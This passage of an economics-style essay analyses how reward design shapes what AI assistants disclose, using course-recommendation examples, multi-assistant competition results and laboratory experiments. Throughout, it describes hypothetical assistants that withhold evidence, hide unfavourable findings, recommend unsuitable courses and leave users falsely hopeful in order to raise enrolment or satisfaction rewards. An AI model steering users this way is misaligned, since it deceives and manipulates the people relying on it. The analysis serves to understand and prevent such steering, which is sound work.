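If the assistant said nothing, she would stay out and get 0. Any bonus now leads to some bad recommendations, because there are always courses so close to break-even for her that even a small bonus outweighs her loss. A small bonus does her little harm, though. Her total loss from a bonus of b is b²/2 until b reaches 0.3, when she has lost everything she could have gained from the assistant.

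The result changes again if the assistant doesn't know her cost. Let g be the density of costs across users and G(m) the share of users whose cost is below m. If the evidence puts the average value of a course at m, that share of users enrols, and the assistant's expected payoff is

v̂(m) = b G(m) + ∫₀ᵐ (m − r) g(r) dr.

The second derivative of v̂ is b g′(m) + g(m). If costs are uniform between 0 and 1, g′ is zero and v̂ is convex, so the assistant discloses everything however large the bonus. Raising some users' estimates of a course adds exactly as many enrolments as lowering others' estimates removes, so only the users' own payoff affects the assistant's choice. A user with a cost of 0.7 then gets the full 0.045. An assistant that learned each user's cost, perhaps from earlier conversations, could use the policies in the table again.

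Kolotilin and colleagues show that, for many common bell-shaped distributions of costs, the sender does best to reveal the exact state below some threshold and lump together all states above it. The assistant would be exact about poor and middling courses but describe all the better ones in the same terms. When the sender puts more weight on the receiver's payoff, the threshold rises and the sender discloses more. The sender also discloses more if acting becomes costlier for every receiver, because receivers then need better evidence before they act.

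### When the best available evidence is imperfect

If the sender and receiver agree in every state, the sender likes full disclosure best. They may still disagree about partial disclosure, which is often all an assistant can offer. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and each course again either suits the user or doesn't. The assistant can run only one of two tests on a course and must report the result honestly.

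| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable courses recommended | 100% | 60% |
| Unsuitable courses recommended | 20% | 0% |
| Enrolment rate | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| User's payoff | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Assistant's payoff | 1.08 | 0.97 |

The user would follow the advice from either test. She does slightly better with the strict one, but the assistant runs the lenient one because it brings in far more enrolments. This is steering, even though the same assistant would tell her everything if it could find out everything. A bonus of 0.08 is enough to produce the disagreement. If the assistant shared the user's payoffs, at any scale, they would rank the two tests alike and could not disagree.

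Full disclosure is always available if the state is defined as the result of the assistant's best investigation, but the two parties must then agree on the best action for every result, including the inconclusive ones. If a result leaves the user's probability at p, enrolling is worth p + b to the assistant and staying out is worth 1 − p. For any p below 0.5, the user stays out, and the assistant agrees with her only if b is below 1 − 2p. At p = 0.4, the largest harmless bonus is 0.2 instead of 1.

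Suppose a user starts at even odds and would enrol without further evidence. The assistant has one more piece of evidence, which is equally likely to move her probability to 0.4 or 0.6. Seeing it would raise her expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.6. But an assistant that gets a bonus of 0.5 when she enrols will withhold the evidence, because its expected payoff is 1 if it does and only 0.85 if it shows her. Questions about what someone will enjoy rarely have conclusive answers, so a developer who wants disclosure on them should probably aim to give the assistant the same payoffs as the user, or at least keep any bonus very small.

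### Rewards for confidence and hope

A developer often can't observe whether a user chose well, so it may instead reward the assistant for something measurable in the conversation, such as how sure or optimistic she sounds. If the reward depends only on her posterior, it serves as v̂, and the assistant does best by disclosing everything when the reward is convex and nothing when it is concave.

The table applies three such rewards to the course example, where p is the probability that the course suits her. The middle column is the sender-optimal policy from the original example.

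| Reward | Silence | 3/7 policy | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence: the larger of p and 1 − p | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Hope: p | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Hope with diminishing returns: √p | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

An assistant rewarded for her confidence tells her everything, because that reward is convex in her beliefs. In this example, her confidence is also her expected payoff, since it is the probability that she is about to make the right choice. Rewarding it therefore gives her and the assistant the same payoff, and the developer doesn't need to learn which courses suited whom. The result depends on her being a sophisticated receiver, because selected evidence can make a naive receiver confident of something false.

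Hope is linear in p, and Bayes plausibility fixes the average of p at the prior, so every disclosure policy produces the same average hope. The assistant is therefore indifferent between policies, and any small additional motive determines its choice. A slight preference against gathering evidence would lead it to stay silent, while even a slight weight on the user's own payoff would make full disclosure optimal.

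When the reward has diminishing returns to hope, the assistant says nothing. This may be the most worrying of the three, because such a reward could easily arise by accident. Suppose a satisfaction score falls sharply when a user learns that a plan won't work, but rises only a little when a hopeful user learns that it will. Training on that score would favour an assistant that leaves people hopeful without telling them whether their plans will work. Users would then lose the whole 0.3 that full disclosure is worth to them, even though the developer would have no stake in any particular choice. Rewards for engagement over time need a separate analysis, because they depend on how beliefs change during the interaction as well as on the final beliefs.

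### Disagreement that does not reduce disclosure

Full disclosure can be optimal even when the sender and receiver disagree in every state. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, a politician chooses a policy a between 0 and 1 and wants it to match the socially best policy ω. A lobbyist can commission a study of ω but would prefer the policy

αω + (1 − α)ω*,

where ω* is above 1 and α is between 0 and 1. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen policy and their ideal. The politician chooses the average value of ω given the study, m. Expanding the lobbyist's loss gives

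v̂ = (2α − 1)m² + terms whose average no study can change.

If α is above 1/2, this is convex in m and the lobbyist commissions a fully revealing study. If α is below 1/2, the lobbyist commissions none, and at exactly 1/2 every study is equally good. The choice depends only on α, which measures how strongly the lobbyist's ideal responds to the facts. Even an extreme ω* doesn't affect it, because ω* changes the lobbyist's expected loss by the same amount whichever study is commissioned.

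In this example the lobbyist never wants a slanted study. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that industry-funded research often seems slanted. They argue that if slanting helps the lobbyist, then probably the audience is not fully rational, the lobbyist can distort results afterwards, or the payoffs differ from those in the example.

Catonini and Stepanov (2023), in *On the Optimality of Full Disclosure*, give a much more general condition for a receiver who chooses how much of something to do. They start from a message that pools two states. The receiver responds with a compromise, and revealing the state would make her do more in one state and less in the other. Splitting the message helps the sender if it gains more from the increase than it loses from the decrease. With subscripts for derivatives with respect to the action, their condition is

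vₐ(a₁, ω₁) / −uₐₐ(a₁, ω₁) ≤ vₐ(a₂, ω₂) / −uₐₐ(a₂, ω₂)

whenever a₁ < a₂ and uₐ(a₁, ω₁) < 0 < uₐ(a₂, ω₂). The numerator is what the sender gains from a little more action. The denominator adjusts for how far the receiver moves when she learns the state: if her marginal payoff changes slowly, she has further to go before she reaches her new optimum. So a little more action must be worth at least as much to the sender when the receiver wants to do more as when she wants to do less. Catonini and Stepanov call this minimal alignment, and they prove that under it any pooled message can be split to the sender's advantage or at no cost, so full disclosure is optimal.

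The condition holds if the sender and receiver have identical payoffs, or if both have squared losses and the sender's ideal action is the receiver's plus a constant. In the second case, the two ratios are ω₁ − a₁ and ω₂ − a₂, each plus the same constant, and the first difference is negative while the second is positive. An assistant that always wants a user to practise an hour a week longer than is best for her would therefore still tell her everything it knows about how much practice she needs. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since full disclosure is optimal in the lobbying example when α is 0.75, even though the condition fails there. The condition also doesn't cover the choice between enrolling and staying out, because it assumes that the receiver can adjust her action smoothly.

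A common interest in success does not always make full disclosure optimal. In their main application, an employer knows how productive a worker's effort will be, and the two share the output in fixed proportions. If the employer is risk-neutral and the worker only mildly risk-averse, full disclosure is optimal. But a very risk-averse worker, for whom extra income quickly loses its value, works less when she learns that her effort is productive, because she can reach a comfortable income sooner. Full disclosure is then no longer optimal, because it reduces her effort just when the employer gains most from it.

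### Closer alignment and disclosure

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender may disclose either more or less when the receiver's preferences become more aligned with its own. They call preferences more aligned if, at every belief, the sender likes the receiver's new choice at least as much as her old one. Such a change never lowers the sender's best payoff. The sender may disclose more because it gains more from informing a receiver who will use the information as it would wish, or less because it needs less evidence to persuade her.

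Disclosure can fall when the user's preferences move closer to the assistant's. Suppose the user of the original course assistant, which earns only from enrolments, becomes keener and will enrol if the probability that a course suits her is at least 0.4, instead of 0.5. The assistant then recommends 64 per cent of unsuitable courses instead of 43 per cent, and enrolment rises from 60 to 75 per cent. If she were keen enough to enrol at 0.3, the assistant would tell her nothing.

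In that case the user's preferences move towards the assistant's. A developer can instead move the assistant's preferences towards the user's by giving more weight to the user's payoff, which has a more reliable effect. In *The comparative statics of persuasion*, Curello and Sinander (2022) study which changes to a sender's payoff lead it to disclose more. Their results imply that adding weight on the receiver's own payoff never makes the sender switch to a strictly less informative policy. To see why, suppose the old policy was more informative than the new one. The receiver does at least as well under the old policy, so the extra weight raises the old policy's value to the sender by at least as much as the new one's. The old policy was already at least as good for the sender, so the sender has no reason to switch.

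Curello and Sinander prove that with two states, as in the course example, the sender's new policy is at least as informative as the old one. With more states, the two policies may be impossible to rank, because the new one may reveal more about some things and less about others. If the sender's payoff depends only on the average state, they identify the shapes of v̂ that guarantee the policies can be ranked for every prior. These include the S-shaped curves common in applications, which are convex at first and then concave. When the payoff depends on more than one feature of the receiver's beliefs, only payoffs that are concave or convex throughout give the same guarantee. An assistant advising on several aspects of a decision could therefore become less informative about one of them after its developer gave more weight to the user's interests.

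## Competition between assistants with different biases

A user who doubts her assistant's motives can ask another assistant. Several biased assistants can together give her as much information as one that shared her goals, even if each alone would steer her. Whether they do depends on what each can disclose and how their biases relate.

### When competitors disclose more than colluders

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that competition may or may not increase disclosure. In their opening example, two companies each sell a drug that works well for a given patient with probability 0.2. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can let patients find out whether its own drug would work for them, or say nothing.

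| | Rival says nothing | Rival discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Company says nothing | 25% | 40% |
| Company discloses | 20% | 34% |

The table gives the company's share of all patients. Each company does better by saying nothing, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded, they would both disclose, because the sceptical patients would then start to buy.

The problem in this example is that neither company can disclose anything about the other's drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica call a setting "Blackwell-connected" if each sender, whatever the others disclose, can add enough on its own to reach any more informative result that the senders could reach together. They prove that the collusive result is never more informative than an equilibrium, whatever the senders want, if and only if the setting has this property. If collusion revealed more in such a setting, at least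 one sender would prefer the collusive result and could bring it about alone, so the less informative result would not be an equilibrium. It is still possible that each result reveals something the other hides, in which case neither is more informative.

Assistants that draw on the same public evidence probably come close to this condition, since any of them can discuss any product, but an assistant with exclusive data does not. The theorem also assumes that disclosure takes no money or effort and that senders choose their policies at the same time. If gathering evidence takes money or effort, each sender may leave the work to the others. If senders move in turn, one may withhold information to avoid prompting disclosures it would dislike. Repeated competition can also reduce disclosure. In *Dynamic Competitive Persuasion*, Whitmeyer (2018) studies two sellers who face a new buyer each period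 and finds that longer horizons lead to less information.

### Two assistants with opposite biases

The user who thinks a course has a 0.3 chance of suiting her now has two assistants. The college's assistant gets her payoff, plus b if she enrols. Her employer's assistant gets her payoff, minus b if she enrols, perhaps because she would work fewer hours. The average of their payoffs is her own. We assume b is above 1, so the college's assistant wants her to enrol and her employer's assistant wants her not to, whether or not the course suits her.

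| | College's assistant alone | Employer's assistant alone | Both, competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment rate | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| User's payoff | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Alone, the college's assistant uses the 3/7 policy and the employer's says nothing, so neither improves on silence for her. To see why competition gives her everything, suppose that under some pair of policies her payoff is U and she enrols at rate e. If either assistant switched to full disclosure, her payoff would be 1 and her enrolment rate 0.3. The switch would change the assistants' payoffs by

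college: (1 − U) + b(0.3 − e)

employer: (1 − U) − b(0.3 − e).

These add up to 2(1 − U). If U is below 1, at least one assistant gains by disclosing everything, so the policies are not an equilibrium. For example, if the college's assistant uses the 3/7 policy, the employer's assistant does better by telling her which courses are unsuitable. If both assistants disclose nothing, the college's assistant does better by telling her which courses are suitable.

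The concave envelope gives the same answer. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, study two or more senders who can each choose any policy, including one whose messages are correlated with the others'. They show that a belief can arise in equilibrium only if every sender's v̂ touches its envelope there, so that no sender would want to tell her more. This holds for the college's assistant at 0 and from 0.5 upwards, and for the employer's below 0.5 and at 1. Only 0 and 1 satisfy both, so she learns the truth. They also prove that, for two senders with payoffs of the form f + bg and f − bg, raising b never adds to the set of equilibria and full disclosure always remains in it, so more extreme opposite biases do her no harm.

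The biases have to point in opposite directions, but they needn't be equal in size. If the college's assistant gained 5 from each enrolment and the employer's lost 2, weights of 2/7 and 5/7 would cancel the biases, and the same argument would work with a weighted sum.

### The weighted-combination condition

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to any number of assistants, long conversations and users with evidence of their own. In the paper's model, each developer commits to a conversation rule, which gives the probability of each possible reply given the conversation so far. A fixed set of model weights is such a rule. The user sees the rules and decides how to question the assistants. She then observes her own evidence, while the assistants all observe the same further evidence. She talks to each assistant separately, works out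 her posterior and acts. Each developer's payoff depends only on the user's action and the state.

With all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the main condition is that there are non-negative weights wᵢ, adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a, ω) + c − u(a, ω)| ≤ ε

for every action a and state ω. The weighted averages of the developers' payoff functions make up their convex hull, and the user's payoff function must lie within ε of it, apart from the constant. No single developer has to be close to her. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical assistants, each with a drug company as its sponsor. If every drug has one maker and every maker sponsors an assistant, the sponsors' interests cancel in the average.

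Their simplest theorem assumes that an aligned assistant, one with the user's own payoffs, could lead her to the best action given all the evidence she and the assistants hold. In every equilibrium, she then gets at least what the aligned assistant would give her, minus 2ε. The proof generalises the calculation for the course. If any one developer switched to the aligned assistant's rule, she would act the same way regardless of which developer switched. In equilibrium no developer gains from this switch, so the weighted average of their payoffs doesn't rise either. That average is within ε of her own payoff both before and after the switch, so the switch would raise her payoff by at most 2ε.

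This result depends on competition. Collina and colleagues construct a trial in which a judge's payoff is exactly the sum of a prosecutor's and a defence lawyer's, and the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. Each lawyer discloses what would be best for them if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor says nothing, because the judge already leans towards conviction, and the defence lawyer groups half the guilty defendants with the innocent. The judge hears both and gets a payoff of 5/3, no more than she would get by convicting everyone, whereas full disclosure would give her 2. Asking several assistants is therefore not enough if each developer designs its own as though users had no other.

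### Noisy users and users who pick one assistant

The first theorem requires the user to learn exactly which action is best. If she learns only roughly how good each action is, slightly different evidence from two assistants could lead her to different actions, and the developers might care a great deal about the difference. Collina and colleagues therefore assume that her choice is somewhat noisy. In each round she honestly reports how good she expects each action to be. At the end she chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff), so a small change in her beliefs changes her behaviour only slightly. They also assume that her evidence and the assistants' are substitutes, meaning roughly that each is less useful to someone who already has the other.

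In every equilibrium she then comes close to the payoff she would get with all the evidence. Her loss is at most 2ε, plus log|A|/λ for her noisy choices among |A| actions, plus an error that shrinks very slowly as conversations get longer. With two actions and λ = 10, noise lowers her payoff by at most 0.07, but just one term in the bound on the remaining error falls below 0.1 only after more than 10²² rounds of conversation. Real conversations may well do much better than this worst case, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for one of ordinary length.

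The remaining theorem drops the assumptions about noise and evidence. The user evaluates all the assistants and uses only the one that would give her the highest expected payoff over the questions she will ask. In every equilibrium she gets at least what an aligned assistant would give her, minus 2ε. This holds even if no assistant could lead her to the best action, because she would choose any developer that switched to the aligned rule, and the outcome would again be the same whichever developer switched. Developers in this model care about what she does even when she uses a rival, and they offer her better advice only to change her actions, not to compete for revenue.

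*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) also studies a receiver who picks one sender. In its main example, a policymaker chooses between two experts, and the paper assumes that each has some chance of sharing her goals. Collina and colleagues do not require this chance and assume only that the senders' biases cancel out.

### Experiments on the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether combinations of models come closer to a person's preferences than any single model. For 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the user, with a prompt to judge like an everyday person with common sense. The assistants were the same model with up to 100 rephrasings of that prompt. For films in the MovieLens dataset, the average human rating stood in for the user, and the assistants were 100 versions of one prompt. The researchers fitted the weights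 for combining the models on part of each dataset and measured the error on the rest.

| With 100 assistants | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in squared error, weights adding up to 1 | about 52% | about 71% |
| Cut in squared error, any non-negative weights | about 52% | about 75% |
| Assistants with non-zero weight (any non-negative weights) | about 18 | about 26 |

The cuts are relative to the best single assistant. The results were similar when the prompts came from six characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, or from fans of six film genres. A third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers from people and nine language models to American opinion surveys. For random samples of 50 respondents, the best non-negative combination of models consistently matched a person's answers better than the best single model.

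These results are encouraging evidence for the geometric condition but weaker evidence about real markets. They measure average error, whereas the theorems require the error to be small for every action and state. They also compare models' expressed opinions, while the condition concerns what developers gain from users' actions. A company's model could rate films just as its users do even if the company profited from steering them to particular films.

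The researchers also computed equilibria of the game in which the user picks one assistant, using two invented sets of payoffs and one based on MovieLens, each with five or six assistants. Her payoff in the worst equilibrium never fell below the theoretical bound, as the theorem requires. It sometimes equalled the bound but was usually higher. In most cases, adding a second assistant raised her payoff significantly.

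### Many users and personalisation

Real assistants serve many people who want different things. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition can serve them all. They assume that each developer's payoff is a sum of parts, one for each user's action, and that each user's payoff is a weighted combination of the different developers' parts for her action. If developers can give each user a different conversation rule, every user gets close to what an aligned assistant could give her with the evidence the developers share. A developer can then win over one badly served user without changing what it tells anyone else.

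If each developer must use the same rule for every user, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose two users, Ann and Bea, have identical preferences and want to learn the same fact. One developer gains 1 if Ann learns it and acts on it, and 3 if Bea stays uninformed and does nothing. The other developer's gains are the same with Ann and Bea swapped. Anything either developer discloses reaches both users, so disclosing the fact would gain it 1 and lose it 3. In equilibrium, both stay silent. With personalised rules, one developer would inform Ann and the other would inform Bea.

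Personalisation had the opposite effect with a single assistant, which could use its knowledge of a user's enrolment cost to steer her more precisely. When assistants compete, they use the same knowledge to offer her a better deal.

A single rule for everybody can still work if each developer can disclose everything it knows and its payoff is a weighted sum of the users' payoffs. Collina and colleagues tested this stronger condition on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users, and found a fitting error 30 to 40 per cent larger than that of the weaker condition. The guarantee also multiplies the error by a factor that depends on how much weight some developer gives each group. With only one model available, the factor for the worst-served group ranged from about 7 to over 10,000, depending on the model. Adding one or two models cut it by orders of magnitude. One new user can also break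 the guarantee for existing users, which can't happen with personalised rules.

### Shared biases

Competition can't remove a bias that all developers share. If every assistant gains b from enrolment, so does every weighted average of them, and ε stays at b/2 however many assistants there are. With b above 1, one assistant can use the 3/7 policy while the rest say nothing, and none of them gains by adding anything, so the user is back at 0.7. Developers probably do share some interests, such as having people rely on assistants more.

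Even the medical example contains a shared bias if the doctor may prescribe nothing. Each sponsor gains when she prescribes its drug, and none gains when she prescribes nothing. With k sponsors who each gain b from their own drug, the average contains a bonus of b/k for prescribing something. This bias does shrink as the number of sponsors grows, because each gains from only one drug.

Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition might also hold because developers try to match the user's preferences and err in different directions. If the errors are independent and average to zero, a simple average of enough assistants will be close to her preferences. With two actions and two states, their formula gives 254 assistants to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, and an ε of 0.1 could still leave her 0.2 worse off. Their MovieLens results suggest that errors don't simply cancel,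 since the plain average of the 100 assistants did worse than the best single one. Those assistants were all one model with different prompts, but developers who train on similar data may also make similar mistakes.

### Evaluation and the choice of equilibrium

To pick the best assistant, the user must know how good each one is for her. Small errors do limited damage. If she leaves her current assistant only for one that is better by more than η, the same proof shows that she loses at most the larger of 2ε and η. A systematic error is worse, because the proof depends on an assistant being able to attract her by switching to honest advice. Someone still working out what she wants may not know for a year whether a course suited her, so she may judge assistants by how satisfied she felt after talking to them, and honest advice might then not attract her.

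Which equilibrium developers reach can matter a great deal when the weighted-combination condition fails, but not when it holds exactly, because the theorems hold in every equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that with two or more senders, full disclosure is always an equilibrium, even if all of them dislike it, because none can take back what another has revealed. They find this prediction unappealing and think it more natural to expect the least informative equilibrium, which the senders prefer.

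Developers may also fail to reach any equilibrium. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, prove that finding a sender's best policy against even one rival is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all large cases. Finding an equilibrium is also intractable in general. These hardness results do limited damage to the theorems, because the theorems' proofs use only one kind of deviation, switching to the rule an aligned assistant would use. When the assistant can disclose all its evidence, a developer can consider that option without solving the general problem.

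An assistant does have to consider full disclosure, though. Hossain and colleagues used neural networks to search for local equilibria, in which no sender gains from a small change to its policy, and typically found ones that the senders preferred to full disclosure. The course example has a local equilibrium that is bad for the user. Suppose both assistants recommend the course to a random half of users, regardless of whether it suits them. A slight change to either policy would leave the user's belief near 0.3, so she still wouldn't enrol and neither assistant would gain. The college's assistant would gain from full disclosure, but a developer that improved it only by small adjustments might never discover this.

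## Commitment, cheap talk and verifiable evidence

The 3/7 policy for the course depends heavily on the assistant's commitment to it. When the assistant finds that the course doesn't suit the user, it must advise against it four times in seven, even though recommending it would have gained an enrolment. If the assistant could choose what to say after learning the facts, it would never advise against the course.

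### The course example without commitment

Suppose the assistant, which earns only from enrolments, can say whatever it likes once it knows whether the course suits her. Economists call this cheap talk because the messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff, nobody can check them and they bind nobody. The assistant would never send a message if another made her more likely to enrol, so every message it sends must give the same chance of enrolment. Her posteriors average to 0.3, so at least one message leaves her at 0.3 or below, where she stays out. Since the chance of enrolment is the same for every message, she stays out whatever the assistant says.

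Suppose instead that the assistant has evidence it can withhold but cannot forge, such as documents she can read herself. If the course suits her, the assistant shows her the proof. She knows it would do this, so if it shows her nothing, she concludes that the course doesn't suit her and decides not to take it.

| Regime | Enrolment rate | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 | 0.7 |
| Commitment | 0.6 | 0.7 |
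| Evidence that can be withheld but not forged | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Commitment benefits the assistant but not this user. She does best when the assistant can't commit to anything, as long as she can check its evidence and knows that it has some.

If an assistant prefers the same choice as the user in every state, she can believe it without commitment or proof. This is the case when the enrolment bonus is below 1, because the assistant then does better by telling the truth than by lying, whatever it finds. Other objectives also favour full disclosure but don't make unverified reports credible. The lobbyist with α at 0.75 would commission a fully revealing study, but would exaggerate the results if it could report them in its own words. An assistant rewarded for the user's confidence would get the same reward for a falsehood she believed as for the truth. A developer who relies on such a reward also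 needs some way to keep the assistant's reports truthful.

### Why silence gives the sender away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the general argument for disclosure in 1981. Suppose the assistant knows how well a course suits the user on a scale from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely, and wants her estimate to be as high as possible. It can show her the true score or say nothing. If it never showed any scores, she would estimate 3, so it would gain by showing a 4 or a 5. Once she expects that, she takes silence to mean a score of 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so the assistant shows a 3 as well. The hidden scores then average 1.5, so it also shows a 2. In the end only a score of 1 stays hidden, and she infers it from the silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

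The argument requires the user to know that the assistant has a score to show. If the assistant may have found nothing, she can't tell whether its silence means bad news or ignorance. This doesn't harm the user who starts at 0.3, because she doesn't enrol after silence anyway. But suppose a user starts at 0.6 and would enrol unprompted, and the assistant finds nothing 70 per cent of the time. It shows proof that a course suits her whenever it can and hides proof that one doesn't. The probability of silence is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82, and the probability that the assistant is silent and the course is suitable is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Her belief after silence is therefore 0.42 / 0.82, or about 0.51, and she enrols. Out of 100 such users, 12 enrol on a course that the assistant has proof is unsuitable for them.

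The assistant can hide unfavorable findings and still persuade her to enroll only if it finds nothing at least two-thirds of the time. If it finds nothing half the time, its silence leaves her with a 0.43 probability that the course suits her, so she stays out. The hidden findings no longer mislead her, but she now distrusts the assistant's silence even when it has found nothing. Of every 100 users, the assistant finds nothing about 50. All 50 stay out, which is right for 20 of them, but the other 30 miss a course that suits them.

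### When the assistant chooses what to look for

So far the assistant's evidence has come from outside, but an assistant that searches for a user also chooses which searches to run. This can let it recover everything it lost by being unable to commit. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, the sender designs and runs its own tests, then chooses which results to show the receiver. It cannot forge results, but the receiver sees neither how many tests it ran nor the results it left out. The sender can still get its full persuasion payoff in equilibrium if it can always run at least one test and the receiver has some response that never gives the sender more than that payoff. An assistant that earns only from enrolments always meets the second condition, because the user can decline to enrol.

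Suppose the course assistant can run either one test or two, with equal probability. Each test always favours a suitable course and favours an unsuitable one 32 per cent of the time. The assistant shows the student a favourable result if it has one. An unsuitable course then gets a favourable report 3/7 of the time, as it does under the sender-optimal policy. When the student sees a favourable result, she allows for a second test she may not have seen. She therefore puts the chance that the course suits her at 0.5, rather than the 0.57 she would infer if she assumed only one test had been run, and she enrols. The assistant gets 60 per cent enrolment, and the student's payoff is 0.7.

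This doesn't unravel, because the assistant chooses its tests before it knows the answer and never runs a conclusive one. Conclusive proof would gain it nothing, since every suitable course already gets a favourable report. But the result concerns the equilibrium that is best for the sender, and another is better for the user. If she refused to enrol without conclusive proof, the assistant would have to look for it, and she would get 1.0.

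The result is exact only if the assistant can always run a test. When it can't, it has to stay silent, and the user must not enrol after silence, because otherwise the assistant would stay silent to hide bad results. Some users then miss suitable courses, which never happens under the 3/7 policy. The assistant loses little, since with a 5 per cent chance of having no evidence it can still enrol 57 per cent of users.

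Showing the user a log of every search would stop the assistant from hiding results, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because the assistant could still run a single imprecise test and report the outcome faithfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a sender gets its full persuasion payoff if its choice of experiment is public and its results are verifiable.

### Laboratory tests of commitment

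In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested these predictions on 384 students at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. This is nearly the course problem, with a prior of 1/3 in place of 0.3. The sender first announced a plan giving the probability of each message for each colour, then learned the colour and could secretly revise the plan. The message came from the announced plan with probability ρ, set at 0.2, 0.8 or 1, and otherwise from the revised plan. In half the treatments senders could say anything, while in the others they could only name the true colour or send a blank message.

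In the course example, talk starts to matter when ρ reaches 4/7. When free to revise, the assistant recommends every course, so even if its announced plan is perfectly honest, it recommends unsuitable courses at a rate of 1 − ρ. The user follows recommendations only if this rate is at most 3/7, so she ignores the assistant when ρ is below 4/7. Above 4/7, the assistant can get its full persuasion payoff. With verifiable evidence, by contrast, the user learns everything until ρ reaches 0.7, and after that more commitment lets the assistant hide more.

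In the experiment, these two thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3. The table gives the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly Bayesian receiver would make. This correlation measures how much information the senders provided.

| | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable, predicted | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Unverifiable, predicted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
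| Unverifiable, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Commitment increased disclosure when messages were unverifiable and reduced it when they were verifiable, as the theory predicts. At ρ = 0.8 with unverifiable messages, the correlation was 0.43 for announced plans and 0.02 for revised ones, so senders promised some honesty and dropped it when they could. With verifiable messages, the correlation was 0.83 for announced plans and 0.99 for revised ones. Receivers also gave more weight to the announced plan when it was more binding.

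The theory's predictions are poor in the last column, where the two rules should produce the same result. A fully committed sender with verifiable messages should hide good news by sending a blank for every red ball and half the blue ones, so that a blank leaves the receiver at even odds. Many senders didn't do this. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness", in which some senders play as if they had no commitment. These senders reveal everything when their messages are verifiable and send uninformative messages when they aren't. If developers or their models behave like this, making evidence checkable protects users even where the theory predicts it makes no difference.

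Real receivers are also harder to persuade than those in the model. An earlier version of Fréchette and colleagues' paper describes a simpler treatment with 70 subjects, in which receivers guessed red only 57 per cent of the time when red was the better bet, and 11 per cent when it wasn't. The 3/7 policy leaves the user exactly indifferent, and many of these subjects would not have followed it at that point. Given how receivers behaved, senders would have earned most by being slightly more truthful than is optimal in theory.

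### Laboratory tests of silence

Unravelling requires receivers to interpret silence correctly, and *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) finds that many don't. The sender in the experiment sees a number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver guesses the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher one. According to the 2018 version of the study, 324 subjects played 45 rounds. Senders reported more than 90 per cent of 4s and 5s and more than 80 per cent of 3s, but only 44.5 per cent of 2s and 11 per cent of 1s, although in theory they should have reported every 2.

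Senders gained by hiding a 2, because receivers who heard nothing and got no feedback guessed about 2.25 on average instead of 1. The receivers' stated beliefs explain the error. They realised that senders hid almost all the 1s, but they underestimated how often senders reported 2s and 3s, so they overestimated the chance that silence meant a 2 or a 3. Some subjects who were shrewd about when to stay silent as senders still guessed too high as receivers when the sender was silent.

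Experience helped only when subjects learned the true number after every round. In those sessions, the average guess after silence fell to 1.90, and behaviour eventually converged to unravelling. Near the end, Jin and colleagues gave some subjects statistics on how often senders had reported each number, but these were not enough. This is discouraging for users of assistants, who seldom find out what an assistant left unsaid. Someone who learns that a course was unsuitable may still not learn that the assistant had information showing this.

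### How far an assistant is committed

A deployed model's fixed weights give it a fixed disclosure policy, but in the theory, commitment works because the receiver sees the policy. If users believed the assistant followed the 3/7 policy and couldn't observe the real one, the developer would gain by releasing an assistant that recommended every course. Users who understood this would ignore its recommendations, so a fixed policy they can't see is still cheap talk.

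Developers publish rules for their models' behavior. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to share relevant information by default, unless other considerations outweigh this, such as the legitimate business reasons of a company that builds on the model. Anthropic also tells Claude not to create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements, and not to influence people in ways that bypass their rational agency. OpenAI's 2025 versions of its Model Spec tell its models to avoid lying by omission by default, which includes deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding. OpenAI also forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, whether through manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis.

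The 3/7 policy would break both sets of rules because the assistant recommends courses it knows are unsuitable. The rules allow more discretion in other cases. For example, a college might have a legitimate business reason for its assistant not to discuss rival colleges' courses, and what counts as "relevant" is a matter of judgement.

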